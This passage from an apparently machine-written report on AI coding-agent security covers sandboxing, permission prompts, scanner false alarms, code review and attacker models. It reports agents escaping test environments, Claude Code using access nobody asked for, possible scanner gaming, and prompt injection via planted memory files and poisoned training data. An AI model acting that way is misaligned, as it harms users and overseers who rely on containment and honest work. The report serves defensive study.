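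Claude Code users can combine the two by switching the sandbox on. But if the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. Claude may also retry a blocked command outside the sandbox if the user or the checking model approves. An organisation can turn off both exceptions. OpenAI's own staff have to run Codex in a sandbox. OpenAI says it allows expected network destinations, blocks certain others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

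Users can also restrict which files can be read. A beta feature described in OpenAI's *Permissions* lets a team block access to all files whose names match a pattern, such as the `.env` files where many projects keep passwords.

### What the research has tested

Developers have little independent evidence for choosing among these controls. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers on the boundary between an agent and the computer it uses, and sorts them into 17 categories. The largest are access control and tests of whether agents can escape or cause harm, with six papers each, followed by isolation designs with five and MCP security with four. The other 13 categories, which include network control and audit records, have only one or two papers each.

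He finds five gaps between these research communities. One is that none of the isolation or access-control papers compares the two approaches on the same attacks, so a team can't learn from them which approach stops more attacks or how much it would gain by using both.

Researchers also mostly test defences against attacks they wrote themselves. One transactional sandbox, which can undo an agent's actions, intercepted every high-risk command in its author's own evaluation. Rules that developers use in practice look much weaker. A system called ShellSieve examined 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and found 69.0% to 98.6% of them fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. The lists are fragile because many different commands can produce the same result. Operating-system rules avoid this problem by restricting the file or connection, whichever command tries to use it. Rashidi proposes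 testing the published defences against the bypasses that ShellSieve found.

The third gap concerns approvals that go out of date. An agent may check a file or web page, then act after the content has changed. It may also accept an MCP tool's description once and trust the tool from then on. Rashidi argues that these are the same problem and that checking again immediately before acting might fix both, but the two groups of researchers studying them don't cite each other. The problem has also affected some versions of Claude Code, which could run code from an untrusted project or leak the user's access keys before the user had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic has fixed both flaws.

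The access-control papers also assume that the policy is correct, but enforcing a policy doesn't prevent harmful actions that the policy permits. None of the papers measures how often people grant too much access by mistake, for example because writing a narrower rule takes more time.

The last gap is that agents sometimes use legitimate access to do things nobody asked for. In one experiment, Claude Code did this in 17.1% of runs when the statement of what it was authorised to do was removed from the prompt, and in none when it was included. A rule that permits deleting files can't distinguish deletions that are part of the task from those that aren't. No access-control paper in the survey addresses this problem, although Claude Code's auto mode tries to by comparing actions with the user's request.

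Rashidi didn't search exhaustively, and he infers several of these gaps from missing citations and comparisons, so he may have missed relevant work. He also didn't repeat any of the experiments.

Entrants at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest, also showed that the agents' own software can fail. They demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, although the companies already knew about some of them. The rules required an attack to cross a security boundary during ordinary use, so persuading the model to say something harmful didn't count.

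### Agents that left their test environments

Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases of AI agents escaping test environments and hacking other systems. These cases show that even expert developers can get containment wrong, but they happened in the companies' own tests, so they don't show how often the sandboxes in Claude Code or Codex fail.

OpenAI began strengthening its research systems in August. SecurityWeek reported that the company now required stronger sandboxes for programs running model-written or untrusted code. OpenAI also rearranged its networks so that an attacker who took over one program could not reach the internet or internal systems through that program alone. In September, after a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

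OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that frontier training now runs with no live internet access and that the company's strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This limits how long an escaped agent can act, but it can't undo what the agent has already done. OpenAI also requires written, evidence-based safety arguments and a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

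### What leaves the sandbox

Rashidi also warns against treating a model's ability to write good code as a substitute for these controls. He cites SecureVibeBench, a set of 105 C and C++ tasks based on real vulnerabilities. The best combination of agent and model wrote correct and secure code for only 23.8% of them. Better models would weaken that evidence, but an agent that writes secure code could still run a harmful command while writing it.

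A sandbox also can't replace checks on the code, because it doesn't protect against flaws in code that a team later deploys. The agent has to be able to write to the project folder, which holds the code the team will release. Anthropic similarly notes that any sandbox with a writable project folder still lets the agent modify the code.

A sandbox's file and network rules allow both the safe and unsafe versions of the mount service, because in each case the agent writes one Java file in a permitted folder and needs no network connection. The versions differ in how that file starts the mount command, which those rules don't check.

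An agent's sandbox can reduce the risk of flaws that come from the internet. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists prompt injection and the inclusion of malware or vulnerabilities among the risks of letting an agent go online. Blocking network access keeps out hostile web pages and packages, but not hostile text already in the repository.

### Isolating the finished program

A sandbox around the deployed program helps only against attacks that need access the program itself doesn't need. Here is how such a sandbox could affect some of the flaws described earlier.

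| Flaw | What isolation could block | What the attacker could still reach |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection in the mount service | Other files, programs and networks | Whatever the service needs, including the right to mount |
| LocalAI reading any file on the disk | Files outside the directories the server uses | Files the server needs, such as its settings |
| A server fetching internal addresses for a stranger | Connections to internal systems | Any address the server has to contact |
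| A bulletin board showing private messages to any user | Nothing | All the messages, because the program has to read them |
| syft putting a password in its reports | Nothing | The password in any report that a user publishes |

The mount service is hard to sandbox because it needs administrator rights. On Linux, these usually include the CAP_SYS_ADMIN privilege, which permits many operations besides mounting. Docker containers don't have this privilege by default, so the service would fail until someone granted it. An injected command might then use it to escape the container. A virtual machine would protect the host better, but the attacker could still reach the service's database and every network share it had mounted.

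Another option is to move the mounting into a small separate program that accepts only a few checked values. The web application could then run without administrator rights, and a flaw elsewhere in it would do less damage. The small program would still have to start the mount command safely.

How the agent wrote the code also affects how tightly a team can confine it. The four safe versions don't need a shell, so a team could forbid the service from starting one. The same rule would break the two unsafe versions, which start a shell for every ordinary mount. If a team wrote its rules by recording what the unsafe service normally does, the rules would allow the shell and therefore part of the attack.

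Isolation can sometimes enforce a restriction that the code lacks. LocalAI's operator, for example, could limit the server to the models directory and the files it needs to run, without reading the code or knowing about the flaw. But someone still has to work out which files the server needs, and a rule that allows too much leaves the flaw exploitable.

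## What do security gates cost developers?

Security gates mainly take up developers' time and attention. When there are too many alarms, prompts and reviews, developers start to ignore warnings, approve requests without reading them, or work around the gates. The gates then catch fewer problems than they did in tests.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a fairly accurate scanner raises mostly false alarms if flaws are rare. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose developers submit 1,000 changes, 10 of which contain a vulnerability. A scanner catches 80% of the vulnerable changes and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. That makes 8 real alarms and about 50 false ones, so only 14% of the alarms are real. The general formula for this share is

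$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

where $p$ is the share of changes that are vulnerable, $s$ is the share of those that the scanner catches, and $f$ is the share of safe changes that it flags.

Halving the false alarms, as OpenAI says it did with Codex Security, would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 24%. For that share to reach 90%, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one in 1,100 safe changes.

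*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 433 alarms from the in-house scanner at Tencent, a Chinese technology company. Of these, 328 (76%) were false. Developers spent 10 to 20 minutes inspecting each alarm, or roughly 40 to 80 minutes for every real bug. The bugs were common programming errors, such as division by zero, and not all would have been vulnerabilities.

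The best AI filters in the study removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms while keeping most of the real ones, and no method cost more than 12 cents per alarm. But GPT-5 filtered out two-thirds of the real vulnerabilities in the test described earlier, so teams would need to check the alarms that a filter discards on their own code.

### When developers act on warnings

Google and Facebook learned that developers can ignore even accurate warnings. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) describes three failed attempts to introduce FindBugs, a scanner for Java. In 2006, Google put the results of nightly scans on a dashboard, but few engineers visited it. In 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings and fixed only 640, partly because many of the bugs were real but unimportant. Google then showed the warnings during code review, but false alarms made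 engineers lose confidence in the tool.

Its successor, Tricorder, also shows warnings during code review, but gives developers a "Not useful" button. If the ratio of these complaints to requests for a fix exceeds 10% for any analyser, the Tricorder team disables that analyser until its authors improve it. The 10% limit is somewhat arbitrary. Google counts any warning that developers don't act on as a false positive, even if the warning is correct. One accurate check drew about one complaint a week until the team reworded its message.

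Google's standard for checks that stop a program from building was stricter and allowed no false alarms. Few security scanners could meet either standard. On the GPT-4o samples that Firouzi and Ghafari checked, a third of CodeQL's alarms and about half of Semgrep's were wrong.

At Facebook, the timing of a scanner's reports also affected whether developers acted on them. According to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019), the company first ran its analyser Infer overnight and assigned 20 to 30 of the resulting issues to developers, who fixed almost none of them. When Infer instead commented on each change during code review, with the same analysis and false positive rate, developers fixed over 70% of the issues it reported.

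Developers attributed the difference to already having the code in mind during review and to the warning usually being about something they had just written. The comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, and the overnight trial was small, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

Facebook instead sent warnings from its security analyser, Zoncolan, to an on-call security engineer, who commented on the change if necessary. The company accepted more false alarms for security problems than for other bugs, and Zoncolan detected 43.3% of its severe security bugs. A check that raises many false alarms can therefore be worth keeping if specialists handle them, though a small company may have no such specialists.

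### Approving prompts without reading them

Coding agents add another kind of interruption by asking permission to run commands. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They reject 39% of the plans Claude asks them to approve, which suggests they pay more attention to larger decisions.

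Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's checking model blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers refused only 6 of the commands that auto mode allowed, so adding their review to auto mode would have blocked few additional commands.

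Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it was making auto mode the default. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. But other evidence also suggests that people approve actions without much thought. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The sample wasn't representative, and the survey can't explain the difference. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and also face more prompts.

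Reading a permission prompt doesn't always help, because it shows the command and not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file. The same paper reports that some users turn off prompts altogether to avoid answering hundreds in a session. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

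A sandbox also reduces the number of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports an 84% reduction in the company's internal use. But someone has to configure the sandbox for each new tool or network connection the agent needs.

Auto mode also reduces interruptions, but it has to balance false alarms against misses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an early version that ran a quick check, then a second check on anything flagged. The quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the actions in which Claude had exceeded its instructions. The second check cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. The miss rates come from only 52 actions. A false alarm usually makes the agent try once more rather than interrupting the user.

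### Twice as many changes to review

Agents also give reviewers more code to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a goal of using AI to double the pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed. It roughly reached the goal ten months later, but the study could attribute only about a 1.5-fold increase to developers' own use of AI.

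Total pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company relied increasingly on AI review.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

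Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than comparable ones without the label. Late in the study, the company began letting AI approve some changes automatically, which removed the delay because those changes skipped human review.

Despite all this, the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change didn't rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it is weak evidence about security. Developers usually revert a change because they notice something has broken, but a vulnerable program can work normally for years. Users of the two unsafe mount services, for example, would have had no reason to complain. Even when someone finds a vulnerability, the team may fix it with a new change instead of reverting the old one.

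AI-written code may get less human review because of who submits it rather than because AI wrote it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that it came mainly from a few people who submit many changes.

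### AI reviewers that reject correct code

Using AI to review code can replace missed flaws with false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested whether five models could judge if correct and faulty solutions to more than 700 short programming tasks met the requirements. With the simplest prompt, the models only had to answer yes or no. With the fullest, they also had to explain any rejection and fix the code. The table shows the results on HumanEval, one of the three sets of tasks.

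| Model | Correct code rejected, simple prompt | Correct code rejected, full prompt | Faulty code accepted, simple prompt | Faulty code accepted, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |

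The full prompt, which asks for faults and fixes, made every model reject correct code more often on all three sets of tasks. Nearly half of the wrong rejections that came with an explanation cited a logic error that didn't exist, and another 14% cited a made-up requirement. Asking for faults and fixes apparently leads models to report faults that aren't there.

For GPT-4o, the full prompt caught 4 more faulty solutions on HumanEval but rejected 77 more correct ones. That could be worthwhile if the faults were serious and someone could quickly dismiss the false alarms. Jin and Chen propose testing both the original code and the model's fix before accepting a rejection, so that rejections would depend partly on test results.

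The models are old, and the study didn't test security, so the rates probably don't apply to current security reviewers. But curl's maintainers had a similar problem with the reports from Anthropic's scanner.

### Should agents replace human reviewers?

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that human review should no longer be mandatory for most changes. He says people reviewing AI-written code tend to approve it because it looks right and passes its tests, so their approval provides little assurance. Human reviewers also can't keep up with the amount of code agents write. He proposes having a separate agent review each change and involving people only if the agent is uncertain or the change is high-risk.

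The evidence from He and colleagues supports Monperrus's description of the problem. Reviewers at the company they studied handled most of their extra work by approving more changes without comment. This shows that rushed human review is weak, but it does not show that AI review is good enough to replace it. Monperrus presents no new experiments, and his claim that agents' reviews are deterministic conflicts with their inconsistent results on CWE-bench.

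He acknowledges that a reviewer may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code, especially if both come from the same model family. He would address this by using frontier models that specialise in security. To reduce misses more generally, he suggests having several agents based on different models review each change, and accepting the change only if they all agree. He would also train reviewers to indicate when they are uncertain.

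These measures could help, but different models still miss many of the same flaws, and a third reviewer added almost nothing in Song's experiment. False alarms also add up when every reviewer must approve the code. Monperrus concedes that no defence against prompt injection is complete.

He would keep human oversight for changes that depend on requirements no agent has been given, such as the unstated policies behind flaws like LocalAI's. But these changes are hard to recognise in advance. A reviewing agent that missed the LocalAI problem, as all six coding agents did, would have no reason to ask for help.

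### The costs of enforcement inside the model

In-model enforcement avoids most of these interruptions, but it has other drawbacks. Security training can make a model's code less likely to work, although the best recent methods mostly avoid this. It might also make the model refuse legitimate requests, such as one for an administration tool that needs a shell. Joint pass rates count these refusals as failures but don't show how common they are.

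Asking a model to reason about security or write several answers also takes more computing time, but computing often costs less than a developer's time. The most expensive of the CWE-bench agents cost $3.87 per attempt to find and repair a flaw, while Tencent's developers spent 10 to 20 minutes just checking whether an alarm was real.

Developers can also see and overrule a scanner's false alarm. If a trained model leaves out a feature because it seems risky, they may not notice until a user needs it.

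Better models can also make a gate more annoying. If training halved the number of vulnerable changes in the earlier illustration, from 10 to 5 in 1,000, the scanner would still raise about 50 false alarms but only 4 real ones. The share of alarms that were real would fall from 14% to 7%, so developers would have more reason to ignore them.

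## What has happened in real projects?

Flaws like those in the benchmarks reach released software, and code review doesn't reliably catch them. Researchers have traced published vulnerabilities, including broken access rules and server-side request forgery, to code written with AI tools. Two large comparisons disagree on whether agents add more flaws than human programmers do.

### Agents' pull requests compared with people's

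*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents with 4,027 from people. All date from December 2024 to July 2025 and come from public GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. In the 8,933 that added Python, JavaScript or TypeScript code, Kraishan searched the new lines for "security smells", patterns that often indicate a weakness, such as a password written into the code or a database query assembled from strings.

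At least one smell appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. The agents were less likely to write credentials into the code (0.9% against 2.2%) or to run text as code (0.2% against 0.8%). Claude Code had the highest rate of the agents, 9.5%, but its pull requests were also by far the largest. Per line of code, every agent's rate was close to the human rate.

Kraishan also followed the merged changes for 90 days.

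| Author | Median lines changed | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 63 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 495 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 96 | 11.4% |
| Human | 52 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 76 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 61 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed from the human rate by more than chance would explain. None of the agents' code needed clearly more follow-up work per line than human code. The revert figures are rough, because Kraishan searched the history of the file each pull request had changed most for commit messages that mentioned a revert. Some of those commits may have undone a different change.

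The security result is less reassuring than it looks because the search covered only eight types of weakness, which did not include missing permission checks. The comparison was also loose, since the human pull requests came from 810 projects that agents also worked on, while the main results include agents' pull requests from other projects. Only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests came from the shared projects. Codex, one of the agents with the fewest smells, wrote nearly two-thirds of the agents' pull requests.

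The agents are also out of date. Kraishan took the pull requests from AIDev, a public dataset that ends on 1 August 2025. *Between the Commits* (2026) points out that the dataset predates recent improvements in AI coding.

### A later study with the opposite result

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) studied 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026. They ran Semgrep on the changed files before and after each commit to find the alarms it added. Per line of source code, agents' commits added 1.14 times as many security alarms as human commits, and 1.51 times as many of the most severe kind. Agents also added slightly more outside packages with known vulnerabilities.

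The researchers then tracked each line to see whether a later commit changed or removed it, and why. Agents' lines and human lines were about equally likely to change overall, but within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the human ones. Security fixes were about 20% more common in agents' code, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Security fixes are also a poor measure of security because they don't account for vulnerabilities that no one has found yet.

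This study and Kraishan's may disagree for several reasons. Semgrep has many more rules than Kraishan's eight categories. Xia and Miller also adjusted for differences between projects and between types of file. The mix of agents probably differed too. Xia and Miller identified agents' commits by author names, email addresses and signatures, such as a line naming Claude as co-author. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, OpenAI's Codex command-line tool leaves no such trace by default. A study that relies on these traces will tend to underrepresent Codex and overrepresent Claude Code, which had the most smells in Kraishan's data.

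Neither study can separate the quality of an agent's code from the kind of work people give it. Developers might give agents small, well-defined jobs and keep the risky ones for themselves, which would make agents look safer than they are. Or they might use agents to build large features quickly, which would make agents look less safe. The code counted as human-written isn't purely human, because developers can paste in AI-written code without labelling it. Xia and Miller note that this probably hides some of the difference between the two groups.

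### Experiments with human programmers

Two user studies from 2023 used random assignment, which solves the problem of who gets which task. Kraishan describes their conclusions as partly conflicting. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry and colleagues found that people with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval and colleagues found little difference in code security between people with and without an assistant.

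The tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. Perry and colleagues chose several short tasks that each depended on a security decision, such as how to encrypt a message. If the assistant suggested a weak method, a user needed some expertise to notice. Sandoval and colleagues had students write a shopping-list program in C, where the main danger was careless memory handling. Students make many such mistakes without an assistant, so using one had less room to make things worse.

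Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because the assistants they covered suggested pieces of code to a person writing the program. Today's agents write whole changes that a person may barely read.

### Which flaws get through review

If reviewers were catching security flaws, rejected pull requests should contain more of them than merged ones. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) provide figures to check this in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*. They selected 675 security-related pull requests, such as vulnerability fixes, from the same 33,596 agent pull requests that Kraishan used, and ran Semgrep on the code before and after each change. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

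| Outcome | Pull requests | Added at least one Semgrep alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 354 | 51 (14.4%) |
| Rejected | 219 | 29 (13.2%) |
| Still open | 102 | 24 (23.5%) |

The merged changes were about as likely as the rejected ones to add an alarm. Reviewers apparently rejected pull requests mostly for other reasons, and Rabbi and colleagues found that inactivity and missing tests were common ones. If reviewers had been rejecting changes because of real flaws, the rejected changes should have added alarms more often, even though some alarms must be false and reviewers were right to ignore those.

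*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that agents' security-related pull requests took longer to review than their other work and were merged less often. But reviewers' extra attention seems to go to things other than the flaws a scanner can detect.

Two smaller results are consistent with this. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined agents' pull requests that drew no comments. Over 98% of them left the number of detected vulnerabilities unchanged, and a change's effect on security had no influence on whether the project accepted it. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), the scanner Bandit raised at least one security alarm on 49 of 322 merged changes. Some projects merged flagged changes without any visible security check or discussion.

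Many changes get no review, according to research cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). Xia and Miller found that agents' code needed about 6% more later changes, relative to human code, for every additional 10 percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review. This is a correlation, and projects that skip review may be careless in other ways too. The later changes include maintenance of every kind, not just security fixes.

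### How long the flaws last

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) tracked flaws after they entered a project, using 302,579 commits marked as coming from one of five AI tools in 6,299 GitHub projects. Static analysis found 22,687 new security issues in 5,142 (1.7%) of these commits. The AI-written commits added about 1.5 security issues for each one they fixed.

One of the issues closely resembles the mount service. In the hysteria2 project, Copilot wrote code that stopped a system service by passing a command to the shell as a string. A later commit replaced the string with a list of arguments. The original wasn't exploitable, because the command was hard-coded, but it would have become dangerous if someone had added user input to it.

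A more serious flaw appeared in Data Formulator, a Microsoft project, when Copilot added a feature that put a user-supplied table name straight into a database query. This could have let an attacker run their own queries. The code stayed in the project for several weeks before a maintainer removed it. Taint analysis is designed to catch flaws like this, where input goes directly from a web request to the database.

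Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the issues they tracked were still in the latest version of the code. The share was almost the same for issues more than nine months old as for those under three months old. This suggests that teams remove most issues fairly soon and leave the rest in place, although some issues disappear only because someone deletes or rewrites the file. Nearly 90% of the issues concerned style and maintainability, so the figure doesn't show how long vulnerabilities last. The study also doesn't compare these issues with flaws in human-written code, so it can't show which last longer.

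### The checks built into GitHub's agents

Since October 2025, GitHub has run security checks on its Copilot agent's code before the agent finishes a pull request. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025), the new code goes through a dependency checker, a secret scanner, CodeQL and a review by Copilot. If any of these finds a problem, the agent tries to fix it and describes what it did in the pull request.

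These checks are on by default and need no separate security licence. Administrators can switch off any of them, for example if CodeQL is too slow on a large project (GitHub, *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools*, 2026). In June 2026, GitHub extended the security checks to other companies' agents that work inside its service, including Claude and Codex.

A person must still review and merge the Copilot agent's work. GitHub doesn't let the agent approve its own pull requests, and the user who asked for the change can't give a required approval either. Neither rule ensures that the reviewer reads the code closely.

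GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) gives the only published result, reporting that the checks prevented "hundreds of potential security leaks and vulnerabilities" in roughly their first seven months. GitHub doesn't say how many pull requests it checked, how many of the problems were real, or how many flaws got through, all of which are needed to calculate a catch rate. GitHub also sells the agent, so the figure is best treated as a sign that the checks find some problems.

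CodeQL has low recall on AI-written code, so the checks will probably miss many flaws. The agent also revises its code in response to the scanner, so there is some risk that it will produce code that passes the scan but is still insecure.

*GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GitHub also scans whole repositories, which could reveal flaws that build up over several changes.

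### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

Scanner alarms are only indirect evidence of harm. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* instead traces confirmed, published vulnerabilities back to the code's author. From May 2025 to 24 March 2026, it linked 78 of them to AI tools and rated 43 of those high or critical.

The researchers collect public security advisories and look for the commit that fixed each vulnerability. They then use Git history to find the earlier commit that added the faulty lines. If that commit carries the mark of one of 40 AI tools, such as a co-author line or a bot's email address, a language model identifies the vulnerability, then judges whether the AI-marked commit caused it or merely touched the same file.

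The monthly count rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

The true numbers are almost certainly higher. The method misses every AI tool that leaves no mark, and some ways of merging code erase the marks that other tools leave. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that relying on a single kind of mark can badly undercount agents such as Claude Code. Only 24% of the 46,831 advisories that the Georgia Tech team scanned had a fix to trace, and the method can't cover closed-source software. Above all, it counts only vulnerabilities that someone has already found. Some errors can inflate the numbers, since the language model can pick the wrong commit as the source of a vulnerability, and a person may have written the faulty line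 in a commit marked as AI-assisted. But these errors are unlikely to outweigh what the method misses.

The rise is harder to interpret than the total. More developers were using agents, so the number of flaws would have grown even if the code had been getting safer. A single popular project can also have a large effect on the count. Of the ten most recent vulnerabilities listed in late March, five were in OpenClaw, a program that lets people direct an AI agent through chat apps. Eight of the ten involved Claude Code, but this doesn't show that Claude Code is less secure than its rivals, because it usually marks its commits and some rival tools don't.

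The number of vulnerabilities reported also depends on how hard people look for them. Epoch AI reports that well-known organisations published about 2,500 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in July 2026, about five times the highest monthly total before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Much of the affected software is older than coding agents. A similar search of AI-written code would raise the Georgia Tech count even if the code stayed the same.

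### Working programs with broken access rules

Several of the listed vulnerabilities are the kind that coding agents handled badly in the Last Secure Code Benchmark. In MyTube, a program written partly with Claude Code, someone who hadn't logged in could register a passkey (a replacement for a password) and gain administrator rights. The feature would have worked normally for its intended users, so their use of it wouldn't have revealed the problem.

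OpenClaw had a similar flaw in its connection to the chat service Synology Chat. The owner could restrict the agent to a list of approved users, but if the list was empty, the program let in everyone who could send it a message. A stranger could then instruct the agent to use its tools. An empty list could reasonably mean "nobody" or "no restriction", and the code implemented the second, less safe meaning.

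The Georgia Tech list doesn't record which checks these projects ran before release, but the earlier evidence suggests which ones could have helped.

| Layer | MyTube's passkey flaw | OpenClaw's empty list |
|---|---|---|
| Training or instructions | Could make the model require a login for any step that grants rights | Could make the model refuse access by default |
| Rule-based scanner | Unlikely to help, because no dangerous data reaches a dangerous operation | Unlikely to help, for the same reason |
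| AI reviewer | Could notice that registration needs no login | Could notice the unsafe default, if it questioned what an empty list means |
| Attack test | Would catch it by registering without logging in | Would catch it by sending a message with the list empty |
| Sandbox around the program | Wouldn't stop the attacker becoming an administrator | Could limit the files and networks the agent reaches for a stranger |

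The attack tests are the most reliable of these, and each takes only a few lines, but someone has to think of them. The AI review is the only check GitHub runs on its agents' code that has much chance of catching either flaw.

Another OpenClaw vulnerability was in a protective layer. The program copied incoming media files into a sandbox folder without checking for links that pointed elsewhere, so an attacker could overwrite files outside the sandbox. The Georgia Tech team attributes that code to Claude Code too. When agents write a program's sandboxes and permission checks, those defences need the same testing as its features.

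## Which layered designs hold up against attackers who adapt?

The designs that hold up best use rules outside the model to restrict what an agent can do once it has read an attacker's text. In tests on bug-fixing agents, these designs cut the attack success rate from nearly 100% to below 5%. But those tests counted visible actions, such as deleting a file, not subtle vulnerabilities in the code. No published study appears to have tested a full set of layers, from training to sandbox, against an attacker who knows the defence and changes approach until something works.

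### Three kinds of attacker

Some attackers never tamper with the development process. They search the released program for a flaw that the agent left by accident. Such an attacker needs a flaw that the model wrote and every check missed, and then has to get past any sandbox around the program. A team checks a change for minutes or hours, while an attacker can study the released program for years.

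Other attackers use prompt injection, planting text where the coding agent or an AI reviewer will read it, such as in a bug report or a repository file. To get a vulnerability released this way, they have to influence the model that writes the code and then get the code past the scanner, the reviewer, the tests and the person who approves it. An AI reviewer may be a weak obstacle because it may read the same planted text.

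The most powerful attackers have tampered with the model or its training data. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which poisoned training data gave models a hidden behaviour triggered only by a specific input, which ordinary testing may never include. In-model enforcement and AI review by the same model are useless here because the attacker controls both. Scanners, attack tests and sandboxes still work because they don't depend on the model's weights.

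The catch rates in earlier sections mostly describe accidental flaws. CodeQL caught about 34% of the vulnerable samples that GPT-4o wrote, but an attacker who can influence the code and run CodeQL can choose a flaw it misses. Adding layers doesn't remove this problem, because the attacker needs only one flaw that every layer misses, even if such flaws rarely arise by accident. An attacker who can query an AI reviewer repeatedly can also find ways to mislead it.

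### Trained models under hostile prompts

Tessa and colleagues tested three methods described earlier: SVEN and SafeCoder, which train the model, and PromSec, which rewrites the prompt. They used Python tasks with tests that check both function and security, then reworded the text around each task, once with hostile wording and once with informal wording that a developer might use. The table shows the share of expected programs that passed the tests.

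| Method | Original wording | Hostile wording | Informal wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 5.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| SafeCoder | 3.0% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| PromSec | 13.3% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

The methods did badly even without an attack, so an attack couldn't make their results much worse. CodeQL, however, rated 99.4% of PromSec's programs secure under the hostile wording, although 70.8% of them didn't work.

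The paper's headline results are higher, at 7.0% to 15.5% with the original wording and 3.4% to 17.6% under attack. They are supposed to count only programs that passed the tests and that CodeQL, the scanner Bandit and GPT-4o all judged secure, so they shouldn't exceed the share of programs that passed the tests. But PromSec's headline figure under attack is 17.6%, while only 3.1% of its programs passed the tests. The test results are therefore safer to use.

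The rewordings mainly stopped the methods from producing working code. The share of programs that ran but failed the tests barely rose for any method and often fell. With the informal wording, SafeCoder produced code in only 45.7% of cases, down from 73.4%. This is a serious failure for users, but it does little to help an attacker who wants a working program with a hidden flaw.

All three methods ran on old models, so the figures are weak evidence about 2026 agents. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) tested newer models. A memory file holds project instructions that an agent loads at the start of every session, so anyone who can change the file can give the agent instructions. The researchers planted files that encouraged insecure code in 36 C and C++ tasks. The coding agents were Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, and OpenCode, running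 two open-weight models.

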